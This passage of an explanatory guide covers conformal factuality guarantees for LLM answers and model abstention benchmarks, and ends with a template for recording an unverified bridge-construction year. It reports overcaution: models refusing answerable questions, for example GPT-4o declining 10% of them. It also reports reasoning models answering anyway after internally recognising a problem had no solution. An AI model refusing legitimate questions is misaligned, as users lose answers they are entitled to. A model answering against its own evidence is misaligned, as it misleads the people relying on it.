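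Mohri and Hashimoto hand-labelled 50 GPT-4 answers from each of three question sets, using Google to check the facts. For short biographies, the share of answers with no claim they judged false or unverifiable rose from about a quarter to about 80%, and the system kept about half of the original claims. So the guarantee also depends on outside evidence. If the designer had labelled the nine bridges from unreliable local histories, the method would guarantee agreement with those histories.

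An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that high factuality targets often produced empty or uninformative answers, even when the model had the reference text. The factuality guarantee also failed when the labelled cases differed from the cases in use.

When a question has a one-word answer, empty replies can hide a high error rate among the answers a system does give. Suppose a system asked for the year each of 100 bridges was built returns nothing for 80, the right year for 10 and the wrong year for 10. Then 90% of its replies contain no false claim, but half of the years it gives are wrong. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes controlling what a set of outputs contains from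 controlling the error rate among accepted answers. A system that gives dates needs the second kind of control, and *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes several methods for it.

Such a method may still have to refuse every case. If written records give the right year for only 60% of similar bridges, and nothing distinguishes accurate records from inaccurate ones, no cut-off can reduce the error rate among the answers to 10%. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves a lower bound on how often a system must abstain and identifies cases where certification is impossible.

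As in the earlier test of a gate, a good average can hide poor results on obscure bridges. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) explains that an exact guarantee for each individual question is impossible with a limited number of labelled cases unless the designer makes strong assumptions. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) instead offers guarantees for groups of cases, and keeps more of the true claims than earlier methods. To get such a guarantee for obscure bridges, the designer needs enough labelled cases about them.

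Guarded correction complicates this further, because a model's answers can change when it sees other models' answers. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) set a cut-off to reach a 90% success rate, using answers that models gave alone. When other models then unanimously backed a wrong answer, the success rate fell to 74%. On questions where the model had low confidence, it fell from 87% to 47%. A designer should therefore set the cut-off using answers from the complete system, including any debate or judge.

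### Whether models know when to abstain

Models don't reliably decline to answer when they lack the information. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details, and found that larger models were little better at abstaining. Training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), the internal activity of reasoning models showed some recognition that a problem had no solution, but the models often answered anyway.

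In tests, newer models differ greatly in how often they abstain. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, always with the option to abstain. They then replaced each correct answer with a wrong one, so abstaining was the only right choice.

| Model | Abstained with the right answer present | Increase after its removal |
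|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | not statistically significant |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 11.1 points |
| All eight models | 0.0% to 63.0% | 5.05 points on average |

The increase was statistically significant only for ChatGPT Astra and for Claude Fable 5.1, which rose by 10.8 points. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model abstains on the right questions. However, the test is somewhat harsh because Wilcox and colleagues count abstaining as a mistake whenever the right option is present, even though a model that has had no exposure to the finding is right to abstain in both versions.

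Instructing a model to abstain when it has no evidence can help. With this instruction, GPT-4o abstained on all 100 questions without evidence in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), while GPT-3.5 abstained on 62. In the study's main test, GPT-4o also refused 10% of the questions it could have answered. Misleading documents are harder to handle because the model appears to have evidence. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) found that instructions to abstain failed in small models that had read misleading text.

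The wording of the question also matters. In *PhantomBench* (2026), models gave false answers 33.4% of the time when asked what a non-existent concept meant, but only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. A system could therefore ask whether there is any record of the bridge before asking for the year. But the models that refused most often on invented concepts also tended to refuse more often on real ones.

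Letting the system decide when to abstain is safer than leaving that decision to the model. The system can record whether the search found a source, whether that source gives a year, and whether it copies another source. If no independent source gives a year, the system can label the answer unverified, no matter how confident the model is.

### Recording an unverified decision

A record of an unverified answer should let a stranger see what the answer rests on and what would change it.

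| What to record | For the bridge |
|---|---|
| Answer and status | Year A, unverified |
| Basis | The model's memory and a local history that cites no source |
| Searches that found nothing | The online newspaper archive for both years and the national bridge database |
| Disagreement | A second model gave year B from memory, and the gate kept year A by default |
| Confidence and its origin | 60%, the share of similar bridges for which the written record gave the right year |
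| What would settle it | The council minutes, on paper in the town archive |
| Next step | The archivist has the question and hasn't replied |

The list of searches should distinguish "found no record" from "didn't look", because finding nothing in a complete archive may count against a year, but not searching it is no evidence either way. The record should also give the number of independent sources, not the number of pages or models that agreed. If it gives a conformal guarantee, it should name the cases the designer used to set the cut-off, so readers can judge whether this bridge resembles them.

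The system needs to include the word "unverified" wherever it publishes the year. Otherwise someone may copy year A onto a web page, and the next search will find that page and count it as a source.
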